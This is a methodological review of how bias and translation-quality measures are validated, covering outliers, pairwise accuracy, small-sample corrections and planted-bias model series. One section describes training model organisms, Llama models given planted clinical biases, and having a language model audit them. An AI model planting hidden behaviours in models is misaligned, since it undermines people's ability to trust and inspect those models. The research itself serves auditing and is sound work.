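The clearest demonstration of the effect of outliers comes from machine translation. Every year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests measures of translation quality by correlating their scores with human ratings of the competing systems. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn reanalysed the 2019 results in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020). Of the 22 systems that translated from English into German, two had human ratings far from the rest.

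| Measure | Pearson, all 22 systems | Pearson, without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word sequences shared with a human translation) | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| ESIM (a trained neural network) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 (similarity to the original text) | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2 seems excellent on the full set of 22 systems, but its scores have no relationship with the human ratings once the two outliers are removed. Mathur and colleagues repeatedly drew ten of the 22 systems at a time, and every measure had a correlation above 0.97 whenever the sample included the most extreme outlier.

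An outlier can also make a measure look worse than it is. For translation from English into Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor system, and its coefficient was −0.77 with that system and 0.13 without it. Both coefficients are worth reporting, because the first shows a serious error and the second describes the remaining systems.

To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues use medians, which extreme values barely affect. With *s* for the human ratings, they compute

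MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

z = (s − median(s)) / MAD

and remove systems with a *z* above 2.5 or below −2.5. They apply the rule only to the human ratings. A system with an ordinary rating and a strange score is evidence of an error by the measure, so removing it would flatter the measure.

*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule, with a cutoff of 3.5, to ratings of texts in Indian languages. Removing outliers generally lowered the correlations for the factual accuracy of summaries but raised most of those for coverage of the main points. For coverage, the rule marked 61 Bengali summaries as outliers and none in the other five languages. When most ratings on a five-point scale are nearly the same, the MAD is small and ordinary low ratings can count as outliers.

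### One-sided models at the ends of the series

The outlier rule does not help with a planted series. For eleven evenly spaced levels, the median is 0.5 and the MAD is 1.483 × 0.3 = 0.445, so the most extreme levels have a *z* of only ±1.12. But the models at 0 and 1 can have an effect similar to that of outliers, because they are the only ones trained on sentences about a single gender.

Suppose a measure gives the model at *b* = 0 the lowest score, the model at *b* = 1 the highest, and the nine models in between the same score, exactly halfway. Its Pearson and Spearman coefficients are both 0.67, above the threshold for significance, although the measure cannot distinguish *b* = 0.1 from *b* = 0.9. If it instead put the nine middle models in a random order, its Spearman coefficient would average 0.45. Eighteen of the twenty coefficients in the 2023 test are below 0.45.

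Ordinary models are probably nearer the middle. In the 2023 manipulation check, "he" had 63% of the combined probability of "he" and "she" for the original BERT and 74% for the original ALBERT. If these shares roughly match the training mix, the two models would be at about *b* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.75. A measure that separates *b* = 0 from *b* = 1 but not 0.5 from 0.6 would be of little use for comparing such models, and its coefficient over the full range would not show the problem.

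*XQ-MEval* (2026) describes a similar experiment on translation measures. Researchers used GPT-4o to insert errors into correct translations in nine languages and had native speakers check them. The researchers then combined the errors to make translations with zero to five serious mistakes, and assembled these into ten artificial translation systems of known quality. Kendall's coefficient between the measures' scores and the known quality was 0.80 to 0.90 for whole systems, but 0.32 to 0.50 for individual translations. The paper warns that large gaps between the quality levels may have inflated the results for systems. Averaging over hundreds of translations also reduces noise, so the gaps do not explain the whole difference.

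A researcher can report the coefficient with and without the end levels, and add a second series with closely spaced levels in the range where ordinary models are likely to fall, such as 0.5 to 0.8. A narrower range lowers the coefficient even for a good measure, so this series needs more runs per level. The best way to judge its results is to check whether the average scores at neighbouring levels differ by more than the noise between runs.

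### Counting correctly ordered pairs

Pairwise accuracy is the share of all pairs of models that a measure puts in the right order. Without ties it equals (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's coefficient, so it carries the same information as τ but is easier to interpret. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, prefer it to Pearson's coefficient because people use measures to decide which of two systems is better.

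Pairwise accuracy also limits the effect of outliers, since an extreme model affects only the pairs that include it. With 22 systems there are 231 pairs, and 41 of them include at least one of two outliers. A measure that ordered those 41 correctly and the other 190 at random would have an expected accuracy of (41 + 95)/231, or 59%. Random ordering of every pair would give 50%, so an accuracy of 59% would reveal the measure's weakness more clearly than a coefficient like YiSi-2's 0.92.

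WMT's methods have moved in this direction. It first used Spearman's coefficient, which heavily penalised measures for reversing the order of systems of almost equal quality, and switched to Pearson's in 2014. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), WMT adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021 in response to the outlier problem, and a "soft" version for ranking systems in 2024. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) reports that a 2026 competition for speech translation measures uses the soft version for whole systems and Kendall's τ_b for individual segments.

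Ordinary pairwise accuracy treats a near-tie and a large difference alike. Soft pairwise accuracy replaces each right-or-wrong decision with a degree of confidence:

soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of (1 − |p_h − p_m|)

Here p_h is the confidence, from 0 to 1, that the first system is better according to the human ratings, and p_m is the confidence according to the measure. Both come from significance tests. For planted bias, the researcher could set p_h to 1 when the first model has the higher level. The result is then the average confidence in the correct order. If the scores at levels 0.5 and 0.6 are so close that the confidence is only 0.55, the pair contributes 0.55, while ordinary pairwise accuracy would count it as fully correct.

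Even a perfect measure may not reach 100% agreement with the standard, because the standard contains errors. Wei and Jia estimate that someone who always knew which translation system was truly better would still disagree with the human ratings on 4.7% of pairs. Removing this noise would change the measured error rates only slightly. For BLEU, the rate of 14.1% would change by less than one percentage point. In a planted series, luck in training can cause a similar problem by making a model more biased than the one a level above it.

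Eleven models form 55 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each model appears in ten of them. One bad training run can therefore distort the results of several pairs at once. A confidence interval for pairwise accuracy should come from resampling models or training runs, not pairs. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) lists three criteria for a method of comparing measures: it should be easy to interpret, distinguish between measures and give stable rankings. Pairwise accuracy is easy to interpret, but with eleven models it changes in steps of almost two percentage points, so similar measures will often tie.

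### Correcting Spearman's coefficient in small samples

Spearman's coefficient is slightly biased in small samples, usually towards 0. Vary and colleagues revive a correction from 1948 that uses Kendall's coefficient. If ρ and τ are the true values in a large population, the average Spearman coefficient in samples of *n* models is

[(n − 2)ρ + 3τ] / (n + 1)

It is therefore off by 3(τ − ρ)/(n + 1). Since τ is usually closer to 0 than ρ, the sample value tends to be too small in size. The corrected estimate is

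ρ_corrected = [(n + 1)ρ_sample − 3τ_sample] / (n − 2)

For example, if eleven models have a Spearman coefficient of 0.60 and a Kendall coefficient of 0.45, the corrected Spearman coefficient is (12 × 0.60 − 3 × 0.45)/9 = 0.65.

The correction is small compared with the random error in a single coefficient. For data that follow a bell curve with a true ρ of 0.60, the average sample coefficient is about 0.51 with five models, 0.56 with eleven and 0.58 with 26. The correction matters more when researchers average many coefficients, because random errors then tend to cancel while the bias remains. Vary and colleagues averaged over as many as 2,000 test inputs. Their average was as accurate with the corrected coefficient and 32 training subsets as with the ordinary coefficient and 96.

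The corrected value can be misleading for a single series. If a measure swaps two neighbouring models and orders the rest correctly, the formula returns exactly 1, whatever the number of models. The correction also assumes that both quantities are random draws without ties. Planted levels are fixed, and they tie when there are several runs per level, so the correction is better suited to averages over many sets of released models.

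## Whether success on planted bias carries over to ordinary models

Nobody knows the true bias of ordinary models, so instead of comparing a measure's scores with a planted level, studies usually check whether the scores predict biased behaviour on some task. The correlations range from about −0.4 to above 0.9, and depend heavily on whether the measure and the task involve the same words and data and use the model in the same way.

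### What a planted series leaves out

Unlike the models in a planted series, ordinary models have no common base, and the differences between them can raise or lower their scores for reasons unrelated to bias. Suppose that each model's score is its true bias plus an offset of this kind. If the offsets are unrelated to the bias, the correlation between score and bias is

r = 1 / √[1 + (σ_o / σ_β)²]

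where σ_o and σ_β are the standard deviations of the offsets and of the true bias across the models. In a planted series every model has the same offset, so σ_o is 0 and r is 1. If the offsets of ordinary models vary three times as much as their bias, r is 0.32 for the same measure. Ordinary models probably also differ less in bias than a series that runs from one extreme to the other, which makes the ratio larger still.

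Planted bias may differ in kind from the bias a model picks up in ordinary training. Ordinary training teaches a model many associations of varying strength, mixed with everything else it learns, while planting usually adds one association or one general tilt in a short period of further training. A measure could therefore detect planted bias but miss ordinary bias.

The most direct test would rank several measures by how well they follow a planted series, then check whether the same measures best predict how ordinary models behave. None of the studies below runs this full test. Kaneko and colleagues' comparison with human labels came close, but those labels describe sentences rather than model behaviour.

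### Planted clinical biases

A model organism is a model that researchers train to behave in a known way so that they can test methods for finding that behaviour. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) planted three biases in copies of Llama 3.1 8B that answered medical exam questions. One bias was to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, another was to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third was to choose low doses for Asian patients.

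For each bias, the researchers generated 1,500 training questions that mention the relevant trait, with the biased answer as the target, and 500 that don't, with the original answer as the target. The second set matters because a model that diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis in everyone gives the "biased" answer to every question about a woman, even though the patient's gender doesn't affect its answers. The researchers therefore kept only models that gave the biased answer often when the trait was present and rarely when it was absent. A manipulation check for any planted stereotype should include both rates.

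They also tested what else the training had changed. Some models learned by imitating the target answers (supervised fine-tuning), others from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer (direct preference optimisation). Among models with an adequately planted bias, imitation lowered medical accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 more than preference training did, on a scale where 1 is the original model's level. Researchers rarely report such damage. Of eleven earlier projects that Wang and colleagues list, all report how often the planted behaviour occurs, but only four fully report general knowledge and none fully reports the quality of ordinary chat.

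The researchers then had a language model audit 163 of the biased models. The auditor saw ten biased answers and had 15 turns to question the model. In some runs, it also had tools that read the model's internal activations. A second language model graded the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. The auditor found the race bias easiest to identify and the age bias hardest. With questioning alone, it did better on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (Spearman coefficient 0.79).

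How much of a bias came to light also depended on how well the model had kept its other abilities, but the direction of this relationship differed between biases:

| Planted bias | Ability kept | What the researchers looked for | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | chat quality | bias-related words in the activations | −0.40 |
| Race | medical accuracy | bias-related words in the activations | 0.49 |
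| Race | medical accuracy | mentions of the bias in the written reasoning | 0.34 |

Wang and colleagues found similar patterns in the auditor's grades. In an older set of 19 models with harmless planted quirks, a tool that reads activations also worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

All 163 models had passed the same thresholds for biased behaviour, yet their biases were not equally easy to find, and part of the difference was correlated with side effects of the training. A bias measure could likewise do well on a planted series because it responds to traces of the training that planted the bias, so its success may not carry over to ordinary models. The correlation was negative for gender and positive for race, so a researcher cannot assume that damaged models always make a test too easy or always make it too hard.

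The study does not settle whether success on planted bias carries over to ordinary models, because it includes no models that acquired a clinical bias in ordinary training. It also tests whether an auditor can name a bias, not whether a score can rank models by how much of it they have. A model that chats and reasons like the original is more realistic in those respects, but its planted bias might still work differently internally from a bias learned from years of medical text.

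One of their techniques could be useful for building a bias series. They averaged the weights of the original and the biased model:

merged weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × biased weights

Varying *q* gives a graded series from a single training run, which removes chance differences between training runs. But *q* is an imperfect stand-in for the level of bias. In one model with the age bias, the rate of biased answers stayed between 0.72 and 0.76 as *q* fell from 1 to 0.8, and dropped below the researchers' threshold only when *q* was 0.6 or lower. Medical accuracy also rose from 0.82 to 0.97 of the original model's level as *q* fell, so the models in such a series would differ in general quality as well as bias.

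### Altered word vectors and bias on tasks

A bias measure can be checked against how biased a system is when it performs a task, a standard that does not depend on how a researcher planted the bias. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether WEAT, the word-vector measure, predicts bias in systems that use the vectors. They raised and lowered the bias of two common types of word vector, word2vec and fastText, by removing some stereotyped or anti-stereotyped sentences from the training text. They also did so by moving stereotyped pairs of words closer together or further apart in the finished vectors.

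After each change, they computed WEAT, trained a system on the vectors and measured its task bias. One system linked pronouns to people in English sentences, and the others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. Task bias was the gap between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct) or recall (the share of true cases it finds).

No relationship held across all the conditions. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias in pronoun resolution for word2vec, but none for fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word. In Spanish hate speech detection, there was no positive correlation for either gender or migrants, except in one narrow condition that the researchers attributed to noise. For the recall gap in English hate speech, the correlation was moderately positive when they altered the finished vectors and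 moderately negative when they altered the text, so the pooled plots showed no clear trend. How the researchers changed the bias affected the result, as it did with the clinical models.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to judge progress in removing bias. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the measure and the tasks had usually covered different biases. One WEAT word list tests whether mathematics is closer to male words and the arts to female words, while the pronoun task tests whether a system expects doctors to be men and secretaries to be women.

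They repeated the English experiments with words taken from each task's own data, and added a race comparison and a second measure, RNSB. Each Spearman coefficient rests on 45 sets of word vectors. The ranges cover both types of vector and the gaps in precision, recall and F1:

| Task | WEAT, standard words | WEAT, matched words | RNSB, matched words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.56 to 0.67 |
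| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.17 to 0.26 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.15 to 0.29 |

For pronouns, matching the words turned a useless measure into a good one, but Katô and Miyao also used the matched words to alter the vectors. The vectors in the "standard words" column had altered associations with science, art and careers, which may hardly have changed how the system treated doctors and secretaries. To separate the two effects, they would have to compute WEAT with the standard words on the vectors altered with the matched ones. The high coefficients are also partly due to overlap between the words used for planting and for testing, as in the inference study.

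The hate speech results may reflect a weak link between word vectors and detection rather than no link. Katô and Miyao reasoned that a stronger association between one group and hateful words should make a detector flag more of that group's tweets, which lowers its precision for the group and raises its recall. The gaps between groups in precision and recall should therefore correlate with WEAT in opposite directions, and F1, which combines the two measures, should barely change. For WEAT with matched words, all eight coefficients for precision and recall have the predicted sign, although only one is significant (0.33, p = 0.021). Katô and Miyao suggest that one reason for a weak link is that a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

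WEAT cannot replace measuring bias on the task itself, even for pronouns, where the correlation was strong. When WEAT was 0, the system still had an F1 gap of about 0.1 in favour of stereotyped sentences.

### The same measure on other data

Orgad and Belinkov kept the models and the measure's formula fixed and changed only the dataset on which they computed the measure. They had trained the models to predict people's occupations from short biographies, using ordinary, balanced or gender-scrubbed versions of the data. The intrinsic measure, called compression, shows how easily a simple classifier can extract gender from a model's internal representations. When they computed it on the biographies, it explained 56.7% of the variation in one measure of task bias, a correlation of about 0.75 in absolute value. When they computed it on the WinoBias sentences, it explained only 2.5%, a correlation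 of about 0.16.

So the same formula can seem valid or useless depending on the sentences used to compute it. Compression on the WinoBias sentences may still measure something real, such as how models represent gender in sentences about workplace disputes, but it did not predict bias in classifying biographies.

The outcome can be just as fragile. In the same study, the researchers correlated a classifier's precision gap for each occupation with the share of women in that occupation's training data. The coefficient was 0.71 on the original test set and −0.89 for the same classifier on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation.

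The sign of the gap in precision between women and men can depend on how common nurses are in each group. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses, and wrongly labels 2% of other women and 0.5% of other men as nurses. If 10% of the women and 1% of the men in the test set are nurses, its precision is 83% for women and 59% for men. If 5% of each group are nurses, its precision is 70% for women and 88% for men. A bias measure that predicted the first gap perfectly would predict the wrong sign for the second.

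### Standard tests and realistic uses

Most people now use language models to write text, a task further from the standard tests than any of these. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compared a typical short test with three plausible uses: writing bedtime stories, inventing user profiles for product design and composing exercises for learners of English. All four concern gender in the same forty occupations.

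In the short test, the model receives a fragment such as "accountant is", and the researchers read off the probabilities that the next word is male or female. For the longer texts, they generated at least thirty per occupation and counted how many were about a man or a woman. They computed the same three scores each time. Neutrality is the average size of the gender gap, skew is the average lean towards men, and stereotype is the average lean towards the gender that is more common in the occupation. The Spearman coefficients between the short test and the longer texts were:

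| Use | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The coefficients average 0.12. Lum and colleagues tested nine models but could not get next-word probabilities for two of them, so each coefficient is based on seven. With seven models, a coefficient must reach about 0.79 to be significant, and the 95% interval around 0.12 runs from roughly −0.70 to 0.80. The results therefore do not support the short test, but they are not enough to conclude that it is useless.

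The same caution applies to their example of choosing a model. In nine attempts, choosing by the short test never identified the model that scored as least biased in the longer texts. Choosing at random among seven models would also have about a 25% chance of failing all nine times. For skew and stereotype, the researchers also counted the most negative score as the least biased, so a model that leaned strongly towards women could rank as the least biased on skew.

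The realistic uses hardly agreed with one another either. Averaged over the three scores, the coefficients between pairs of uses were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. This limits what any measure could achieve. If *k* outcomes have an average correlation of r̄ with each other, the highest average correlation that a single measure can have with them is

√{[1 + (*k* − 1) × r̄] / *k*}

For these three uses it is about 0.63. A low average correlation therefore comes partly from using one number to predict three different behaviours. Lum and colleagues therefore recommend testing for bias in the use that matters, though they note they have not validated their own three tests for practical decisions.

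### From scores to decisions

Bias in the scores a model gives people can also differ from bias in the decisions based on those scores. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, had ten models score job applicants' résumés and students' essays. They then simulated giving a limited number of places to the highest-scoring candidates. The selection gap is the difference between two groups in the share of candidates selected, and the qualified gap is the same difference among qualified candidates.

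They tried to predict these gaps with three common measures and one that they proposed. The average gap is the difference between the groups' mean scores. Jensen–Shannon divergence and earth mover's distance both measure how far apart the groups' score distributions lie. The proposed measure, rank-biserial correlation, compares every candidate from group A with every candidate from group B:

rank-biserial correlation = share of pairs in which A scores higher − share in which B scores higher

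The Pearson coefficients were:

| Measure | Résumés, selection gap | Résumés, qualified gap | Essays, selection gap | Essays, qualified gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The average gap fails on résumés because those scores had long tails. Suppose that four candidates from group A score 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.20, and four from group B all score 0.98. The average is 0.79 for A and 0.98 for B, which suggests a bias against A. But if an employer draws one candidate at random from each group and hires the one with the higher score, the candidate from A gets the job three times out of four. The rank-biserial correlation is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which correctly indicates a bias in A's favour.

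In this example the selection gap is also 0.5. The two quantities are always equal when two candidates, one from each group, compete for one place. The study used larger pools, but the researchers still calculated both the measure and the outcome from the same scores, so part of the high correlation is built in. The result is good evidence against using average gaps to predict who gets selected, but weaker evidence that the rank-biserial correlation would predict real hiring, where people may overrule the model and the applicants differ from those in the test.

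A model can also have an association without using it in decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class background. In the association test, each model divided 100 points between higher- and lower-status schools or universities for a person with a given surname. In the decision test, it scored identical applications for university places, jobs, fellowships or legal aid under different surnames.

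Elite surnames received 6 to 62 more high-status points than common ones, depending on the model. Yet the effect on decisions was at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, and for five of the eight models it was practically zero by a limit set in advance. Across the eight models, the Pearson correlation between the effect on decisions and the association between surname and status was 0.20 (p = 0.63).

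The coefficient is weak evidence because its 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The decision effects were nearly all close to zero, so most of the variation between them may be noise. The sizes of the associations and decision effects are more informative. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but no meaningful effect on decisions, so an association score that large would be a false alarm for anyone worried about these decisions. The finding may not extend to vaguer tasks, because each application contained four kinds of relevant evidence and most decisions came with explicit instructions on how to weigh that evidence.

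### Why agreement between measures is weaker evidence

When researchers have neither a known level of bias nor a trusted outcome to check a new measure against, they often compare it with existing measures. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) introduces BiasLens, which uses a model's internal representations of concepts, and validates it partly by correlating its results with those of established measures. The correlation was close to 1 for two Gemma models when the established measure was based on gaps in F1, but lower when it was based on the probability a model assigns to a sentence (for example, 0.49 for Gemma 2 2B).

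Some of these comparisons included only occupations for which the older measure showed a significant bias. Removing the cases near zero can inflate a correlation. For example, if two normally distributed quantities have a correlation of 0.40, keeping only the third of cases in which one of them is furthest from its average raises the correlation to about 0.57.

Even a high correlation with an older measure says surprisingly little about the true bias. If the new measure has a correlation of r₁₂ with the old one, and the old one has a correlation of r₂ with the true bias, then the new measure's correlation with the true bias can lie anywhere between

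r₁₂r₂ − √[(1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂²)] and r₁₂r₂ + √[(1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂²)]

If both correlations are 0.7, the range is −0.02 to 1. The new measure may be perfect, or it may agree with the old one only in its errors, for instance because both respond to word frequency. A planted level cannot share that kind of error with the new measure, because the researcher sets it without using any bias measure. Side effects of the planting can still distort the result, but researchers can test for those with controls.

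Disagreement between two measures is more informative than agreement because it limits how strongly both can correlate with the same bias. If each had a correlation of 0.9 with the bias, their correlation with each other would be at least 0.62. If they are uncorrelated, they cannot both have a correlation above 0.71 with it.

Asgari, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared seven measures on eight language models and nine collections of text. Even measures of the same general type were often independent. For example, StereoSet's test had no correlation with another measure based on word probabilities. Models from the DeepSeek family reversed the rankings found for most other models. With only eight models, some of this disagreement may be due to chance. But *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana,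 Rooney and colleagues, 2025) and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* also found that widely used methods rank the same models differently, and it is unlikely that all these measures track one common bias well.

### Finding the cause of a low correlation

A low correlation between a measure and an outcome can mean that the measure is poor, that the outcome is a poor standard, or that the two concern different biases. The most convincing studies change one of these and keep the rest fixed. Cyberey and colleagues replaced the measure and kept the outcome, and the coefficient for the résumé selection gap rose from 0.13 to 0.86, so the original measure, the average gap, was poor. Orgad and Belinkov changed the make-up of the test set and kept the classifier, and the outcome reversed, which suggests that the outcome was a poor standard. When Katô and Miyao changed the words, a near-zero correlation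 for pronouns became a strong one. Their design is confounded, but the best explanation is that the measure and the outcome had concerned different biases.

A low correlation could also come from a lack of variation, as in the surname study, or from noise in the measure, which limits how highly it can correlate with anything else. When Lum and colleagues reworded the prompts for the Llama 2 models, the results of the short test varied more than those of any of the realistic uses.

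A planted series can help to separate these causes. The researcher plants the bias that the task is meant to reveal, then checks whether the score and the task bias each follow the planted level:

| Score follows the level | Task bias follows the level | Likely cause of a low correlation in ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | differences between base models, too little variation in bias, or other biases |
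| yes | no | a poor outcome, or a bias that does not affect the task |
| no | yes | a measure that misses this bias |
| no | no | unclear, since the planting may have failed |

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had most of what they needed for such a table, because they altered the vectors themselves. But they correlated WEAT with task bias instead of correlating each with the amount of alteration. When the correlation was low, they could not tell from their plots which of the two had failed to respond to the alteration.

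### A protocol with eight criteria

In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2024) replace the single decisive test with eight tests from the social sciences, each of which adds some evidence for or against a measure. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how far a planted series could help with each test.

| Criterion | What it requires | Use of a planted series |
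|---|---|---|
| Face validity | the measure passes basic sanity checks | yes, as one such check |
| Content validity | it reflects a theory of what bias is | no |
| Convergent validity | it agrees with other credible measures of the same bias | partly, by comparing measures on the same models |
| Predictive validity | it predicts credible measures of related things | only if the researcher also measures an outcome |
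| Hypothesis validity | it helps to answer scientific questions about bias | partly, for questions about training data |
| Consequential validity | its use has good social effects | no |
| Agreement between annotators | scores stay stable when the annotators change | no |
| Sensitivity | scores stay stable when settings change | yes, by rescoring the series with other settings |

The protocol begins with a definition. Bommasani and Liang define social bias as the difference between the associations found in a text or model and a set of reference associations, which the researcher has to state. With groups *j*, observed shares pⱼ and reference shares p⁰ⱼ, their default score is

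bias = Σⱼ |pⱼ − p⁰ⱼ|

If a text links "scientist" to men in 30 passages and to women in 10, the observed shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The bias is 0.5 against a reference of equal shares, but 0.1 against a workforce that is 70% male. Whether the text counts as strongly or slightly biased therefore depends on the reference. A planted series requires the same choice, because someone has to decide which training mix counts as unbiased.

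For face validity, Bommasani and Liang checked whether their scores matched common stereotypes for professions with a strong gender imbalance. The scores matched, except for "librarian" in some settings. For predictive validity, they compared measures with trends in US employment. Their own measure for word vectors correlated strongly with these trends, while some older measures correlated negatively or not at all.

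Employment figures are at least independent of any language model. But they describe society, so a measure that follows them shows how closely word vectors reflect the labour market, not how a hiring system built on those vectors would treat applicants. Abdullah X's results suggest that the first does not always predict the second.

The protocol covers much that a planted series cannot, above all whether the measure fits a stated theory of bias and what happens when people use it. But it is slower, and its results are harder to combine, because a measure can pass some tests and fail others, with no rule for weighing them. The protocol also has no separate criterion for discriminant validity, so a measure that mostly tracks general quality might pass several of the tests, particularly if the measures it is compared with have the same fault. A planted grid that varies bias and quality independently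 would detect this, so the two approaches work better together.
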